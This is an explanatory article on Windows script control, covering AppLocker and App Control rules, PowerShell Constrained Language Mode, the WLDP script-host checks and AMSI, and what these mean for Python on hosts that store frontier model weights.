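# Script control in Windows: application control rules, PowerShell Constrained Language Mode and AMSI, and what they suggest for Python on hosts with frontier model weights

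## Why can a list of approved programs not control scripts?

Application control is a security policy that lets only approved software run on a computer. An administrator lists approved code in an allowlist, and the operating system blocks everything else. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (2015), written by Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, contrasts this with antivirus software, which blocks known bad activity and permits the rest. The difference matters most against new malware, which application control blocks because it isn't on the allowlist, even though it matches no antivirus record. The Australian Signals Directorate, the Australian government's cybersecurity agency, ranks application control among the most effective ways to protect a system, but advises organizations to keep their antivirus software as well.

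Some approved programs are interpreters, which read instructions from a text file, called a script, and carry them out. Examples include PowerShell, the command language that administrators use to manage Windows, and Python. If an interpreter is on the allowlist, it will start, and what the computer does then depends on the script.

### What a rule proves about a file

An allowlist needs some way to recognize a file, and the usual choices are its hash, its publisher and its path.

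A hash is a short value that a computer calculates from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the contents changes the hash. A hash rule therefore approves one exact file, whatever its name or location. Hash rules take work to maintain because every update produces a new hash, and the new version will not run until someone adds that hash to the list. Sedgewick and colleagues note that someone must also remove the old hash, or a superseded version with a known vulnerability stays approved. However, according to Microsoft's *Understand Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) policy rules and file rules*, the hash Windows normally uses leaves out the part of the file that holds the digital signature, so a publisher can re-sign a program without breaking the rule.

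A publisher rule relies on that signature, which proves who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. Updates usually need no new rule, because the new version carries the same publisher's signature. Microsoft's *Understanding the publisher rule condition in AppLocker* explains that an administrator can narrow the rule to one product, one file name or a minimum version. A minimum version can block old, vulnerable releases, whose signatures are still valid. Without such limits, the rule approves everything the company has signed. It cannot approve unsigned software, which includes much of what organizations write for themselves. Requiring any signature at all is still a useful filter. In 2019 Microsoft reported that 96% of the malware in a recent analysis of its own security data was unsigned.

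A path rule approves whatever is in a given folder. Because it contains no information about the file itself, it survives updates better than other kinds of rule but gives the least assurance about what it approves. It is only as strong as the permissions on the folder. Microsoft's *Understanding the path rule condition in AppLocker* gives the extreme case of a rule that allows the whole C drive, and therefore any file that a user saves in a personal folder. Less obvious cases are common. The Australian Signals Directorate's basic path rules for AppLocker, Microsoft's older application control system, allow scripts in the Windows folder but exclude eleven locations beneath it, including folders for temporary files and printer queues. App Control for Business, the newer system, checks by default that only administrators can write to an approved path.

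In practice, administrators mix the rule types. In Microsoft's example, a department has many servers that mostly run software from known companies, plus one unsigned program written in-house. The administrator builds a reference server, then generates publisher rules for the signed software and a hash rule for the in-house program. The administrator first runs the policy in audit mode, in which Windows records what it would have blocked without blocking it, and then enforces it. The only routine upkeep is a new hash whenever the in-house program changes.

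### Programs that Windows loads, scripts that an interpreter reads

These rules work because the operating system itself has to load a program's machine code into memory before the program can run. It also loads the libraries of shared code (DLLs, on Windows) that the program uses. Since it loads these files as code, it can compare them with the policy before any of their instructions run.

A script never goes through that step. The interpreter opens the script like any other document, reads the text and acts on it. To the operating system this is an ordinary file read, and nothing in the read request marks the contents as instructions. There may not even be a file, because a person can type the instructions in or the interpreter can receive them over a network. text/plain's *Smart App Control* (2026), a blog post on the consumer version of Microsoft's application control, lists the Windows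 loader and the script engines as the two separate sources of the code that the feature evaluates.

Suppose an administrator approves python.exe, the Python interpreter for Windows, by its hash. A user passes Python a script that prints today's date. Windows calculates the hash of python.exe, finds it on the list and loads the program. Python then reads the script and prints the date.

Later the same user, or someone who has taken over the account, passes python.exe a different script, which copies a very large file to another disk. Windows calculates the hash of python.exe, gets the same value as before and loads the program. Python then reads the script and copies the file. The hash rule, the strictest kind available, worked correctly both times, but the hash doesn't cover either script. A publisher or path rule for python.exe would have given the same result. The command that started Python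 includes the script's name, but the rule for python.exe ignores it, and a name would prove very little anyway.

File permissions do not distinguish the two cases either. Microsoft's *Application Control for Windows* notes that a process has the same access to data as the user who runs it. If the user's account can read the large file, so can any script the user runs.

Adding the scripts themselves to the list works for some languages. Microsoft's *Understanding AppLocker Rules*, which covers Windows Server 2008 R2, lists five script formats that AppLocker rules can govern, including PowerShell files and Windows batch files, but not Python files. An administrator could still record the hash of the date script as approved, but the entry would have no effect unless some program checked scripts against it before running them. The interpreter is the natural place for that check because it is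 the program that reads the script and then executes it.

Microsoft calls an interpreter that makes this check an enlightened script host. Microsoft's *Script enforcement with App Control for Business* says that App Control does not control scripts run by other interpreters, such as many third-party Java and Python engines. A policy that allows one of these interpreters therefore implicitly allows every script passed to it.

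The remaining option is to keep Python off the machine. Sedgewick and colleagues note in a footnote that when an application control product can only permit or block a whole class of scripts, it generally blocks them by blocking the interpreter. This may be right for an office laptop, but it is impractical on a machine whose work is done in Python.

### Why model weights raise the question for Python

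Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and a frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable software and hardware can run the model without repeating the training that produced it, which is why published security levels for weights treat theft as the central threat. Weights are stored as ordinary but very large files; a trillion numbers at two bytes each fill two terabytes. The machines that hold them run Python because researchers and engineers use it, with libraries such as PyTorch, to write most of their code for training, testing and serving models, and they change that code all the time. The second script in the example, which copies a large file, is therefore a fair sketch of a weight theft. Most of these machines run Linux, however, so the design of AppLocker and App Control can carry over to them, but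 not the products themselves, which are made for Windows. Linux has its own application control, such as fapolicyd, a service that the Australian Signals Directorate points to for this purpose.

### AppLocker, Device Guard, WDAC and App Control

Microsoft has renamed its products often enough that documents a few years apart describe the same system under different names.

AppLocker came first, with Windows 7 in 2009, and built on an earlier feature, Software Restriction Policies. Its main advantage is still that its rules can apply to particular users or groups. Microsoft's *AppLocker* describes the feature as defense in depth, meaning one layer among several, and recommends App Control where the goal is robust protection against a threat.

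Microsoft announced Device Guard for Windows 10 at the RSA Conference in April 2015. According to VentureBeat's *Microsoft's Device Guard locks down Windows 10, only allows running trusted apps*, its main selling point was that it could use hardware and virtualization to isolate the decision about whether to trust an app, so that even malware with full system privileges would struggle to change that decision. AppLocker had no such protection from a hostile administrator. Redmond Magazine's *The Schwartz Report* (2015) quoted a blog post by Microsoft product manager Chris Hallum, who expected Device Guard to help against script-based malware but left Java applications and document macros to antivirus software. Microsoft therefore acknowledged from the start that Device Guard would not control some code that runs inside other programs.

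Device Guard combined the allowlist, then called "configurable code integrity", with a feature that used virtualization to protect the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel protection needed hardware and drivers that some older machines lacked, and many customers concluded that they could not use the allowlist without the hardware. To correct this, Microsoft's *Introducing Windows Defender Application Control* (2017) gave the allowlist its own name, soon shortened to WDAC. It also estimated that only about 20% of Microsoft's customers used any application control, often on only some of their devices, and attributed this to the work of keeping the lists up to date.

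Scripts added to that work. In the May 2019 update to Windows 10, Microsoft added path rules to WDAC and proper support for turning off script enforcement, the part of the system in which interpreters check whether a script is approved. Microsoft's reason for the option was that customers wanted to split their projects into stages and deal with programs and drivers before scripts.

The current name, App Control for Business, appears in Microsoft's announcement of Windows 11 version 24H2, which came out in 2024. The name WDAC appears in older documents and some current ones.

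Microsoft still develops App Control, whereas AppLocker will receive only security fixes, according to Microsoft's *How App Control works with PowerShell*. In a Microsoft event listing from March, Poulsen (2026) advertised a new script enforcement model for App Control. It was intended to make behavior consistent across script hosts, which was evidently still a goal more than a decade after Device Guard.

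### Approval, restriction and detection

For the interpreters that cooperate, the Windows design separates three questions that are easy to run together.

An allowlist can also cover scripts, but the interpreter has to request the check because the Windows loader never handles the script file. The check has the same limits as it does for programs. A valid signature proves who signed the script, not that the script is harmless, and an approved script that accepts instructions from outside can still do damage on someone else's behalf.

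Another question is what an unapproved script may do. Some script hosts refuse to run it. But administrators also type commands directly into PowerShell, and these commands are not in a file that anyone could have approved. Blocking them all would make PowerShell useless for interactive work, so it has a Constrained Language Mode, which allows ordinary commands but blocks the features that give access to arbitrary code.

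The remaining question is whether the script's content looks malicious. To check, a program passes the text to the installed antivirus software through the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) and gets back a verdict. This is again the antivirus approach of looking for known bad things, so it needs no allowlist, and the verdict doesn't show whether anyone approved the script.

The file-copying script shows why it helps to distinguish these controls. If it were written in PowerShell and run on a machine with all three, it would fail the approval check because it is not on the list. If PowerShell then ran it in Constrained Language Mode, the copy might well succeed, because the restrictions Microsoft lists cover things like creating new types and calling unapproved program components, not copying files. A malware scan would also have difficulty telling the script from a backup job, since backup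 jobs copy large files every night. Most of the protection against this kind of theft has to come from refusing to run unapproved scripts, together with limits on which accounts can read the file and where the machine can send it.

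## How does Windows decide what happens to a script?

Microsoft describes script enforcement as a handshake between App Control and an enlightened script host. App Control decides what should happen to the script, and the host carries out that decision because only the interpreter can stop a script.

### From the policy check to the log entry

Suppose a user starts PowerShell on a machine with an enforced App Control policy and runs a script from a personal folder. The policy approves PowerShell but not the script.

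Windows checks PowerShell as it would any other program, and loads it. PowerShell then calls a Windows function to find out whether a policy is active. The result depends on the options the administrator set in the policy. Microsoft notes that, by default, an App Control policy restricts only code that runs in the kernel, such as drivers. Option 0 extends the policy to ordinary programs and scripts, but also setting option 11 turns off script enforcement.

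Once PowerShell finds an active policy, it opens the script and queries App Control. App Control checks the file against its rules in a fixed order, described in Microsoft's *App Control Admin Tips & Known Issues*. Deny rules override allow rules. A file that matches no rule counts as unapproved, unless the policy also allows files based on their reputation or the tool that installed them.

Depending on the answer, PowerShell then runs the script normally, runs it with restrictions or blocks it. Here it would usually run the script with restrictions, in Constrained Language Mode.

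App Control also writes an event to a log that it shares with AppLocker. According to Microsoft's *Understanding App Control events*, event 8037 means that a script passed the policy and event 8029 that it failed an enforced one. Event 8028 means that the policy was in audit mode and the script would have failed under enforcement. For scripts that fail, event 8038 adds details of each signature on the file. Server Core, the edition of Windows Server without a desktop, does not include the events in this log.

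Event 8029 describes the script as "blocked", but it records the result that App Control returned, not what the host did next. In this example, the log would contain a "blocked" event for a script that ran, and an investigator who took the event literally would wrongly conclude that none of the script's commands had taken effect.

### The older call and the newer one

Script hosts query App Control through a set of functions whose names begin with Wldp, short for Windows Lockdown Policy. The older function is WldpGetLockdownPolicy. According to Microsoft, if a host calls it without naming a file, the result shows whether the policy is off, in audit mode or enforced. A host can also call it about a particular file. If the result is "enforce", the policy does not allow that file, and PowerShell runs it in Constrained Language Mode. No result from this function makes PowerShell refuse to run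 a file.

The newer function, WldpCanExecuteFile, returns a decision about the file itself. Microsoft defines three possible answers:

| Answer | Meaning | What PowerShell does |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | The file passes the policy | Runs it in Full Language mode, with a few restrictions |
| Blocked | The file fails the policy and should not run | Reports an error and does not run it |
| Require sandbox | The file fails the policy, but the host may run it in a restricted mode if it has one | Runs it in Constrained Language Mode |

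A host that has no restricted mode should treat "require sandbox" as a refusal, but Windows does not enforce this instruction to the host's developers. The function only returns a value, so a badly written host could ignore it and run the script anyway.

Every version of PowerShell from 5.1, which comes with Windows, to the current 7.x releases supports the older function. Microsoft says that from version 7.3, PowerShell uses the newer function for individual files but still uses the older one for the state of the whole machine. The newer function requires Windows 11 build 22621 or later, and PowerShell falls back to the older behavior where it is missing. The same unapproved script could therefore run with restrictions on one machine and fail with an error on another.

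Microsoft's documentation also says that version 5.1 does not support the newer function. But staff at Patch My PC, which makes update-management software, found that PowerShell 5.1 on Windows 11 version 24H2 checks for the function and calls it if it exists. This finding rests partly on reverse engineering, but they also replaced a PowerShell library with its version from the previous Windows release and saw the handling of scripts change. The PowerShell version number alone is therefore not a reliable guide to how a machine treats scripts.

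The newer function also closes a gap between checking a file and using it. If a host submitted a file name for approval and opened the file only afterwards, an attacker could replace the file in between, and the host would run something that App Control had never examined. Microsoft's *WldpCanExecuteFile function (wldp.h)* tells developers to open the file first and submit the open file for approval. It also tells them to treat the approval as expired once they close the file, and never to store it for later.

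When a file passes an enforced policy, App Control records the result in attributes that the kernel attaches to the file, and reuses that result until the policies change. It doesn't do this for policies in audit mode, so a machine can run slower in audit mode than under enforcement.

Two related functions let a host also request a decision about code that is held in memory or arrives as a stream, even if it was never in a file. Microsoft wants hosts to adopt the newer functions. The new script enforcement model that Poulsen advertised in March 2026 was meant to let organizations stop using "vintage" programming interfaces, presumably including WldpGetLockdownPolicy.

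### Signed scripts need a trusted root

If an organization signs its own scripts, the root certificate behind the signature must be in the device's store of trusted roots, and the App Control policy must allow the signer. The root is at the top of a chain in which a certificate authority issues the signer's certificate, another authority may issue that authority's certificate, and so on. Windows checks script signatures with WinVerifyTrust, its general function for checking signatures. A signed program only needs the policy to allow its signer.

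For example, a company might run its own certificate authority, sign both a program and a PowerShell script with one certificate, and approve that signer in its policy. On a laptop that has the policy but not the company's root certificate, the program would run, but the script's signature would fail validation. The administrator would have to install the root certificate before the script counted as approved. App Control's signer rules also support RSA signatures but not elliptic-curve ones. An administrator can approve a file with an elliptic-curve signature by its hash instead.

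Approving one script does not approve the other code it loads. If an approved PowerShell module depends on a second module, the policy must allow both. The same applies to dot-sourcing, where a script inserts the contents of another script file into itself. Microsoft advises against dot-sourcing.

These rules can restrict even Microsoft's own scripts. Microsoft publishes instructions for approving the PowerShell scripts that belong to Defender for Endpoint, its security product for organizations. Without the right rules, features that depend on those scripts do not work as expected.

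### How AppLocker handles scripts

AppLocker has a separate set of rules for scripts. According to Microsoft, they cover only files with the extensions .ps1 (PowerShell), .bat and .cmd (batch files), .vbs (VBScript) and .js (JavaScript). The default rules allow everyone to run scripts from the Windows and Program Files folders, and allow administrators to run them from anywhere. A script in an ordinary user's personal folder is therefore unapproved, and the user normally cannot copy it into either of the allowed folders, though the Australian Signals Directorate lists exceptions.

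AppLocker relies on extensions only for scripts. Its rules for programs apply to any file in the Windows program format, whatever the file's name, because attackers can easily change an extension, according to Microsoft's *Working with AppLocker rules*. Scripts are plain text and have no common internal format to check.

AppLocker also leaves enforcement to the host, and its log can be misleading in the same way. Microsoft's *Querying Application Control events centrally using Advanced hunting* says AppLocker's event 8007 means that the script can't run. But PowerShell still runs a script that AppLocker has "blocked", using Constrained Language Mode.

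Before applying that mode, PowerShell has to check whether AppLocker is enforcing a policy. AppLocker has no function for checking this, so, according to Microsoft, PowerShell creates two temporary files, a script and a module, and tries to run them. If AppLocker restricts them, PowerShell treats the machine as locked down. Both file names begin with "__PSScriptPolicyTest_", so an administrator can tell where the files came from.

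PowerShell runs this test in one temporary folder and treats the result as true of the whole machine. Under the default rules it works for ordinary users, because their temporary folder is outside the approved locations. If an administrator added a rule that allowed everything in that folder, the test files would run and PowerShell would wrongly treat the machine as unrestricted. Patch My PC reports that, since a security update in May 2025, PowerShell on Windows 11 24H2 has evaluated each script individually instead of relying on the test files.

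Some rules change meaning when administrators move from AppLocker to App Control. In a reply on the page for Poulsen's event, Jeffrey Sutherland of Microsoft said that App Control policies apply to the whole machine and can't target particular users. He also said that App Control requires the complete certificate chain, whereas AppLocker's signer rules don't follow the chain to its root.

### One unapproved script in five interpreters

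The script from the earlier example, which copies a very large file to another disk, is now on a machine with an enforced App Control policy and script enforcement turned on. Someone has written five versions of it, each for a different interpreter. The policy approves all five interpreters but none of the scripts, and the user's account has permission to read the file.

| Version | What the interpreter checks | What happens | Does the file get copied? |
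|---|---|---|---|
| PowerShell script (.ps1) | Whether the policy allows this script | It usually runs in Constrained Language Mode; PowerShell 7.3 or later refuses it if the answer is "blocked" | Yes, unless PowerShell refuses the script |
| VBScript run by cscript.exe | Whether the policy allows this script | cscript.exe refuses to run it | No |
| HTML Application run by mshta.exe | Whether any policy with script enforcement is active | mshta.exe blocks all code | No |
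| Batch file (.bat) run by cmd.exe | Nothing about the batch file; App Control checks any programs it starts | It runs | Yes |
| Python script run by python.exe | Nothing | It runs without restrictions | Yes |

Constrained Language Mode does not stop the PowerShell version because it still allows file copying. The programs that come closest to applying an allowlist to scripts are cscript.exe, which runs VBScript and Microsoft's version of JavaScript from the command line, and wscript.exe, its counterpart for scripts that use windows and dialog boxes. Both run only approved scripts.

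HTML Applications are small programs written as web pages. Their host, mshta.exe, blocks all code, approved or not, when a policy with script enforcement is active, so adding this version of the script to the allowlist would not help. MSXML, a Microsoft library for processing XML documents, blocks code in the same way.

App Control doesn't restrict batch files themselves, which is surprising given that cmd.exe is part of Windows. It checks any program that a batch file starts, but a script that only copies files needs no other program, because cmd.exe has a built-in copy command. Microsoft recommends blocking cmd.exe if nobody needs it, or allowing it only when particular programs start it. AppLocker's script rules do cover batch files, and in December 2025 a moderator on Microsoft's support forum recommended them to an administrator who wanted to control .bat and .js files.

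Normally cmd.exe reads a batch file piece by piece as it runs, so someone can change the later commands after the file has started. Brink's *Enable or Disable Enhanced Security and Performance for Batch and CMD files* describes a setting in 2026 builds of Windows 11 that prevents this. Administrators and people who write App Control policies can turn it on, but it doesn't control whether a batch file is allowed to run.

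The Python version also leaves no script event in the log, because App Control writes these events when a script host queries it, and python.exe never queries it.

### Option 11 and the limits of audit mode

Option 11 turns off enforcement for PowerShell, wscript.exe, cscript.exe, mshta.exe and MSXML. Microsoft's 2019 announcement also listed MSI installer packages. Windows Server 2016 and Windows 10 version 1607 do not support the option, and setting it there can cause unpredictable behavior.

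When several policies are active on one machine, setting option 11 in only one of them may not keep PowerShell out of Constrained Language Mode. Suppose an administrator enforces one policy for programs, with option 11 set, and then adds a second policy in audit mode, without option 11, to see which scripts it would affect. Commands that users type into PowerShell will now run in Constrained Language Mode, because one policy is enforced and another has script enforcement turned on. To restore the full language for typed commands, the administrator would have to set option 11 in every policy.

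Audit mode does more than keep a record. If script enforcement is on, mshta.exe and MSXML still block all code in audit mode. Some versions of Windows also always enforce Option 19, which applies the policy to .NET applications and the libraries they load while running. (.NET is the Microsoft programming platform on which PowerShell is built.) An administrator who turns on audit mode as a trial may therefore break a working application.

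Audit mode can also miss problems that enforcement will cause. Before version 7.4, PowerShell ran unapproved scripts without restrictions under an audit policy, and the log showed that a script was unapproved but not which of its commands would fail under enforcement. PowerShell 7.4 logs the restrictions that would apply while letting the script continue. Enforcement can still cause problems after a clean audit log, partly because of a check on the shared components that scripts and programs use.

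### A separate list for COM objects

The Component Object Model (COM) is a Windows system that lets one program use parts of another, as when a script controls Excel. These parts, called COM objects, are often compiled code in files that the policy already allows. But approving a file as part of a program is different from letting any script use its COM objects, because an object may be able to do things that the script could not do by itself.

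App Control therefore has a separate allowlist for COM objects, which administrators can extend or shorten. A host can check an object against this list by calling another function, WldpIsClassInApprovedList. If App Control blocks the object, it logs event 8036. Option 11 does not turn this list off, so even in an organization that has postponed script enforcement, a script may fail because it needs an object that isn't on the list.

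AppLocker has no comparable list, but PowerShell 7.2 and later partly compensate by stopping scripts from using COM objects directly when AppLocker has locked down the machine. PowerShell's own commands can still use COM internally.

Audit mode does not check whether a COM object's registered identifier matches its code. Windows and .NET normally tolerate a mismatch, which an attacker could exploit to run a different object from the one intended. When App Control enforces a policy on ordinary programs, .NET refuses to load a mismatched object. It logs nothing when this happens, and administrators cannot turn the check off. The lasting fix is for the application's developer to correct the registration.

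### Interpreters that do not take part

Any interpreter could make the same checks. Microsoft has assigned identifiers to certain script hosts, but it also provides a general one for every other program that calls WldpCanExecuteFile, so an interpreter's developers can add the call without waiting for Microsoft to recognize their product. Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser, supports the same calls.

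Most interpreters from other companies do not use them, and Microsoft advises administrators to ask the vendor whether an interpreter does before approving it. App Control has no other way to apply its script rules inside the interpreter. If the policy allows an interpreter without this support (an "unenlightened" host) to run, Microsoft warns, "you implicitly allow all scripts run through that host."

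## What can PowerShell still do in Constrained Language Mode?

An unapproved PowerShell script usually runs in Constrained Language Mode, one of four modes that determine how much of the PowerShell language a script can use. This mode allows most of the language and mainly restricts access to .NET, the programming platform PowerShell is built on.

Almost everything a PowerShell script handles is a .NET object. Each object has a type, such as text, a date or a network connection, which determines what data it holds and which operations, called methods, it offers. Normally a script can create objects of almost any type and call their methods. Microsoft's *PowerShell Constrained Language Mode* (2017) warns that scripts can use many .NET types to call any function in Windows. A script with full access to .NET can therefore do much the same as a compiled program that the policy would have blocked.

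### The four language modes

Microsoft defines each mode by what a user or script can run in it. In the table, a module is a package of PowerShell commands.

| Mode | What it allows | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Full Language | The whole language | By default, and for approved scripts on a machine with a policy |
| Constrained Language | Ordinary commands, with a few exceptions, and most of the language, but only approved types | For typed commands and unapproved scripts on a machine with an AppLocker or App Control policy |
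| Restricted Language | Commands, but no assignments or method calls, and by default only five variables | When PowerShell reads a manifest, the file that describes a module |
| No Language | Commands only, without scripts or variables | In remote sessions that limit a user to particular tasks |

Just Enough Administration, a Microsoft system for limited remote access, uses No Language mode. Someone who has to collect logs from an important server or restart one of its services gets only the commands for that job and can't open files directly. Constrained Language Mode is for administrators who need a general-purpose shell on a machine that should run only approved code.

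### Why Microsoft kept the shell usable

Microsoft's *PowerShell Constrained Language mode and the Dot-Source Operator* (2018) presents the mode as an exception to the usual choice between allowing a program and blocking it, intended to leave administrators a working shell. Most everyday work still succeeds. For example, an administrator looking into a slow server can list the running processes, sort them by memory use, save the list to a file and repeat this on twenty other servers. Variables, loops, functions and error handling work, and the administrator can start other programs that the policy approves.

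Microsoft's 2017 post recommends lockdown policies for high-value systems where an administrator might be malicious or an attacker might have stolen an administrator's credentials. Constrained Language Mode prevents such a person from using PowerShell to get around the allowlist. However, the built-in commands, called cmdlets, mostly keep full access to system resources, so an administrator in a constrained session can still delete files and stop services.

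PowerShell 7.4 and later display a message at startup when a session is constrained. In older versions, the first sign may be an error from a command that works on another machine.

### What the mode blocks

Some of the restrictions prevent a script from creating new compiled code. Normally, a script can pass C# source code to the Add-Type cmdlet, which compiles it into a new .NET type. That type could call any Windows function, and nobody could have approved it beforehand because it didn't exist until the script ran. PowerShell blocks its own "class" keyword for the same reason, since Microsoft regards PowerShell classes as another way to write C# type definitions. It also blocks the "Configuration" keyword, which describes how a machine should be set up, to prevent attackers from injecting code through it.

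Microsoft's reference page on language modes says that the Add-Type cmdlet can still load signed .NET libraries, but the company's page on App Control lists the whole cmdlet as disallowed. By either account, a script can't compile its own C#.

Constrained Language Mode also restricts the use of existing types. PowerShell has a list of about 95 approved type names, including those for text, numbers, dates, IP addresses and XML documents. A script can't create objects of any other type, call their methods or change their properties. The same rule covers indirect routes, such as using the ForEach-Object cmdlet to call a method on each item in a list.

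Microsoft has continued to find gaps in these restrictions. The reference page already said that users could change properties only on approved types, but *Announcing PowerShell 7.7 GA Release* (Helmick, 2026) lists additional protection against changing properties on other types among the changes in November 2026. The changelog in *PowerShell 7.7.0 RC1 has been released* shows separate fixes for ordinary assignments and for assignments made through the `ForEach()` method.

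COM objects, Windows components that let scripts use code from other programs, pose a similar risk. Microsoft's 2017 post explains that they can expose Windows functions that haven't been properly hardened against attack. The reference page lists only three permitted objects: one for storing pairs of names and values, one for searching text, and one for working with files and folders. Allowing the last one is consistent with the rest of the design, which relies on the user's permissions to control file access.

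In Constrained Language Mode, PowerShell also converts values only to approved types. If a command expects a number and a script supplies the text "22", PowerShell automatically converts the text to a number. Converting a value to a more complicated type may require running that type's constructor, the code that creates a new object. If any type were allowed, a script could use conversion to run a constructor without explicitly creating an object.

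### A six-line script

Suppose a user saves a short script in a personal folder that the policy doesn't approve. The script lists the files in a reports folder, and PowerShell runs it in Constrained Language Mode.

| Line | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `$files = Get-ChildItem C:\Reports` | Runs | Get-ChildItem is an ordinary cmdlet that lists a folder |
| `$title = "weekly reports".ToUpper()` | Runs | Text is an approved type, so the script can call its methods |
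| `foreach ($f in $files) { "$title - $($f.Name)" }` | Runs | The mode allows loops, and scripts can read an object's properties |
| `[System.Console]::WriteLine("List finished")` | Fails | Console is not an approved type, so the script can't call its methods |
| `$index = [System.IO.FileInfo]"C:\Reports\index.txt"` | Fails | The line converts text into an unapproved type |
| `Add-Type "public class Report { }"` | Fails | The line compiles new C# code |

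By default, PowerShell reports an error for each of the last three lines and carries on. The user still gets the list of files.

The three lines that fail are all harmless. The first only prints a message, which a script could also do with an ordinary cmdlet. PowerShell allows or blocks a line based on the types and operations it uses, regardless of its purpose. This makes the mode predictable, but harmless scripts often need changes.

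If the organization signs the file with a certificate that the policy approves, PowerShell runs the script in Full Language mode and all six lines work. If someone then edits the file, the last three lines fail again. They also fail if the user pastes them from the signed file into the prompt, because PowerShell always constrains commands entered there on a machine with an enforced policy.

### The boundary between approved and unapproved code

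An approved module runs in Full Language mode even when the session that uses it is constrained. Many commands that come with Windows depend on this. For example, Microsoft signs the module that contains Install-WindowsFeature, a command that adds components to Windows Server. A user in a constrained session can run the command, and the module's code can use any .NET types it needs, including ones the user can't use directly.

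This is only safe if users can't reach every part of the module. Suppose a company signs a module with two functions. One restarts a particular service and is meant for everybody. The other is an internal helper that creates an object of whatever .NET type it is given and calls one of its methods. A constrained user who could call the helper would regain most of what the mode blocks.

A PowerShell module exports the functions that users can call, either by naming each one or by using a wildcard, which exports every function whose name fits a pattern. On a locked-down machine, PowerShell restricts wildcard exports even in approved modules. It reports an error if a module uses a wildcard and also relies on dot-sourcing, which inserts the contents of another script file. Otherwise, an attacker could plant a script for the module to insert, and use it to reach the module's private functions.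 PowerShell also removes functions that a wildcard would export from modules nested inside the main one, so a user may just find that a command is missing.

PowerShell also prevents dot-sourcing between approved and unapproved scripts. If an unapproved script could dot-source an approved one, it would gain access to all the approved script's functions, including internal ones. An unapproved script dot-sourced by an approved one could interfere with the approved script's variables and functions.

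Microsoft's 2018 post demonstrates the rule with a main script that dot-sources a helper script. The helper's one function calls a method on an unapproved type. When neither file is signed, PowerShell loads the helper, but the method call fails. When only the helper is signed, PowerShell refuses to load it. The script works only when both files are signed. Microsoft advises keeping all parts of a script at the same level of trust and checking that each one is safe before approving it.

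That advice doesn't work for the profile file, a script that sets up a user's PowerShell session at startup. PowerShell dot-sources the profile into the interactive session, which is always constrained under an enforced policy. An unsigned profile runs but can't use the full language. If an administrator signs it, PowerShell won't load it, because the profile and the session are in different language modes. Microsoft's only solution is to keep the profile simple and leave it unapproved.

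The boundary can also stop people from using approved commands. In Microsoft's example, an approved module has a command that opens a connection on a given port, and the module defines its own type for the port. When a user enters 22 as the port number, PowerShell has to convert it to that type. The conversion needs a constructor that the constrained session can't run, so the command fails. It would have worked if the command accepted a plain number.

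Another cmdlet, Enter-PSHostProcess, normally lets a user attach to a different PowerShell process on the same machine to debug it. The user could then read information from that process or run code inside it. PowerShell disables the cmdlet on locked-down machines, even for approved scripts.

PowerShell also protects approved code from the session around it. An attacker might define a function with the same name as one that an approved script calls, hoping the script will run the attacker's version. PowerShell therefore hides unapproved functions when approved code searches for a command. It also always uses constrained mode for Invoke-Expression, a cmdlet that runs text as PowerShell code, because it cannot verify that the text is trustworthy.

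None of this helps if a function that an approved module deliberately exports has a security flaw. A constrained user who can inject code through that function can run that code in Full Language mode. Microsoft therefore recommends a careful security review before approving any module, which is difficult when a publisher rule covers everything a company has signed. The 2017 post promised a separate guide to writing secure scripts, but more than a year later a reader asked where it was.

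### Why setting the mode by hand gives no protection

A user can put a PowerShell session into Constrained Language Mode by changing a single setting. Microsoft says this is useful only for experimenting, because the user can start a second PowerShell process that runs in Full Language mode. When the session is constrained but the machine isn't locked down, PowerShell disables Start-Job, a cmdlet that runs commands in a new process.

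Some people have tried to apply the mode more widely with __PSLockdownPolicy, an undocumented environment variable that Microsoft created for debugging and testing. In its 2017 post, Microsoft calls the variable unwise for enforcement because an attacker can easily change it. PowerShell also has naming conventions for test files that switch a script to the full language. Neither feature can override an enforced App Control policy.

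Even if Constrained Language Mode were set permanently, it would achieve little without an allowlist, because it lets users start other programs. A user who needed a blocked feature could get it from an unapproved program or another interpreter. Microsoft designed the mode to work with application control, which is supposed to block those programs.

PowerShell also runs on Linux, but Microsoft says PowerShell can detect a lockdown policy only on Windows, so no system policy enforces Constrained Language Mode on Linux.

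### What the mode costs in practice

An organization that adopts the mode has to find every script that needs the full language, then sign it, rewrite it or approve it in some other way. Software companies whose products rely on PowerShell have had to do the same.

PowerShell code has to be in a script file before it can be signed, but extensions for Windows Admin Center, Microsoft's tool for managing servers, sometimes kept it as text inside a configuration file. Microsoft's *Extension support for the management of Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) enforced infrastructure* tells developers to move this code into signed script files and to export each function by name. Developers must also look for places where an extension assembles a script from pieces of text while it runs, which was already risky because a user's input could become part of the code. If developers don't make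 these changes, Microsoft suggests adding a notice that the extension doesn't support machines with enforced policies.

Ansible, a tool that configures many computers from one place, used to fail completely on Windows machines with App Control. Ansible's *Windows App Control* says that it has supported these machines since version 2.19, but describes the support as experimental. An organization has to sign both the script that starts Ansible's modules and the lists of hashes that identify approved modules. Custom scripts run in Constrained Language Mode unless someone signs them separately. Ansible's module for installing Windows updates still doesn't work.

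Ansible can also invalidate a script's signature by changing the script's line endings or removing the line break at the end. One of its standard ways of reading a file removes that line break by default, so a script that an administrator signed correctly could still run with restrictions.

Ansible's signing tool has the opposite problem of approving too much. By default it signs every module in a collection, including any that could let a user run arbitrary code. The documentation recommends leaving out modules that the organization doesn't need. This takes more work, but every signed module runs in Full Language mode, where an attacker could exploit a flaw in it. Ansible also usually runs as an administrator and could remove an unsigned App Control policy, so the documentation recommends signing the policy too.

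Citrix's *PowerShell Constrained Language mode* (2026) explains that the monitoring software uberAgent, which collects performance and security data, relies on several programming interfaces, most of which need the full language. When the mode blocks them, uberAgent's log shows "PermissionDenied", which an administrator could easily mistake for a file permissions problem. Citrix recommends approving the scripts by publisher or by folder. As with any path rule, ordinary users must not be able to write to an approved folder.

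Microsoft Defender for Endpoint needs such rules too. The instructions require version 10.8804 or later of its sensor, the part that runs on each machine. Defender can adjust how it starts PowerShell to suit the constrained mode, but some of its scripts still need the full language. Microsoft recommends a narrow publisher rule for these scripts, and advises organizations to record who requested each exception, why, and when to review it. These records matter because exceptions accumulate. A company that approves scripts for its security product, its monitoring software and its automation tool lets three suppliers run unrestricted PowerShell on its machines.

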